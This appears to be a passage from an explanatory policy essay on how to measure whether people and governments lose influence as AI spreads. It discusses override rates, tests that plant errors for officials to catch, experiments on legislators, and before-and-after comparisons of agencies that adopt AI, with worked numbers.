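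Other proposals measure conditions that might lead to a loss of influence. *The AI Power Disparity Index* outlines an aggregate measure of how much power different actors have to shape AI and its uses. *AI-Amplified Democratic Backsliding* presents a pilot index of how vulnerable countries are to AI pushing them towards authoritarianism. In one pathway it considers, AI replaces workers and governments depend less on broad income taxes. Such indexes may help researchers decide where to look, but a vulnerable country could still have a responsive government.

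RAND is developing "agency audits," which would assess how a new AI model might affect people's agency, meaning their ability to make decisions. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system handles.

Override rates are easy to record but hard to interpret. In this imaginary department, officials reject only recommendations that are wrong.

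| | Recommendations that are wrong | Share of errors officials catch | Recommendations officials override |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Later, if the AI improves and officials pay more attention | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Later, if the AI stays the same and officials pay less attention | 20% | 25% | 5% |

The override rate halves in both of the later cases, although officials have better control in one and worse control in the other.

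### Testing officials

Researchers could distinguish the two cases by planting errors. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests sending human overseers examples that they should flag and seeing whether they do. This test needs far less data than estimating the national slope does. If officials used to catch 90% of planted errors and now catch 60%, about 30 examples in each period would give a roughly 80% chance of detecting the drop.

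A commenter on the post objects that such tests focus on failures that are easy to anticipate and ignore institutional incentives. For instance, an official may spot an error but say nothing for fear of liability, or a department may take too long to correct it. Researchers could partly address this by recording whether the final decision changed, not just whether someone raised the problem.

These tests show whether officials control AI, but the public also needs to influence officials. Scudder and Grillos recommend measuring each step between what the public wants and what the government does. Suppose legislators learn of 80% of the changes in opinion in their districts and act on half of those, and agencies carry out 90% of what legislators decide. Then 36% of the changes affect policy. If agencies came to carry out only 45%, that share would fall to 18%, but a study of legislators' votes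 would not detect the drop.

To monitor legislators, researchers could repeat the New Mexico experiment every few years, giving survey results to a randomly chosen half of the members each time. If the results stopped affecting votes, legislators might no longer care what their constituents wanted, or they might already know, perhaps because AI tools had given them good estimates of local opinion. To distinguish these explanations, researchers should first ask legislators what they think their constituents want. If their guesses were poor and accurate information still made no difference, there would be more reason to worry that they no longer cared.

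### Comparing agencies before and after they adopt AI

Government agencies adopt AI at different times, so researchers can compare agencies that have adopted it with those that haven't. For example, researchers could measure how often an agency changes a proposed rule after someone raises a valid objection in a public consultation. The people judging which objections are valid shouldn't know which agencies use AI.

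Suppose that the agencies that adopt AI used to act on 40% of valid objections and now act on 25%. Over the same period, the figure for agencies without AI fell from 40% to 30%. If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, AI accounts for only 5 points of the 15-point fall:

Effect of AI = (25% − 40%) − (30% − 40%) = −5 points

The remaining 10 points might come from a new president or from budget cuts that affected both groups. Comparing the AI-using agencies only with their own past would have made the effect look three times as large.

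Researchers would need about 730 independent objections from each group in each period to detect a ten-point effect with 80% power. Objections to the same rule usually aren't independent, so researchers would need more than that, spread over many rules and agencies. This is still much more realistic than collecting two decades of national surveys.

The main weakness is that agencies choose when to adopt AI. Those with the largest backlogs might adopt it first, and might have become less attentive to the public even without AI. A government could solve this problem by randomly choosing which agencies adopt it first. If it can't do that, it could use a fixed rule, as Brazil did when it introduced voting machines in larger municipalities before smaller ones.

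Researchers also need records from before each agency adopted AI. They can reconstruct some of these from published drafts, comments and final rules, but they can't run tests on past officials. Agencies that haven't yet adopted AI are therefore the best places to start planting errors and recording how officials handle objections.

This comparison would miss any effect that AI has on all agencies at once. If officials throughout the government cared less about citizens because the government no longer needed their work and taxes, agencies with and without AI might become equally less responsive, and the comparison would show no difference. Only comparisons with other countries or with the past could reveal that kind of loss.
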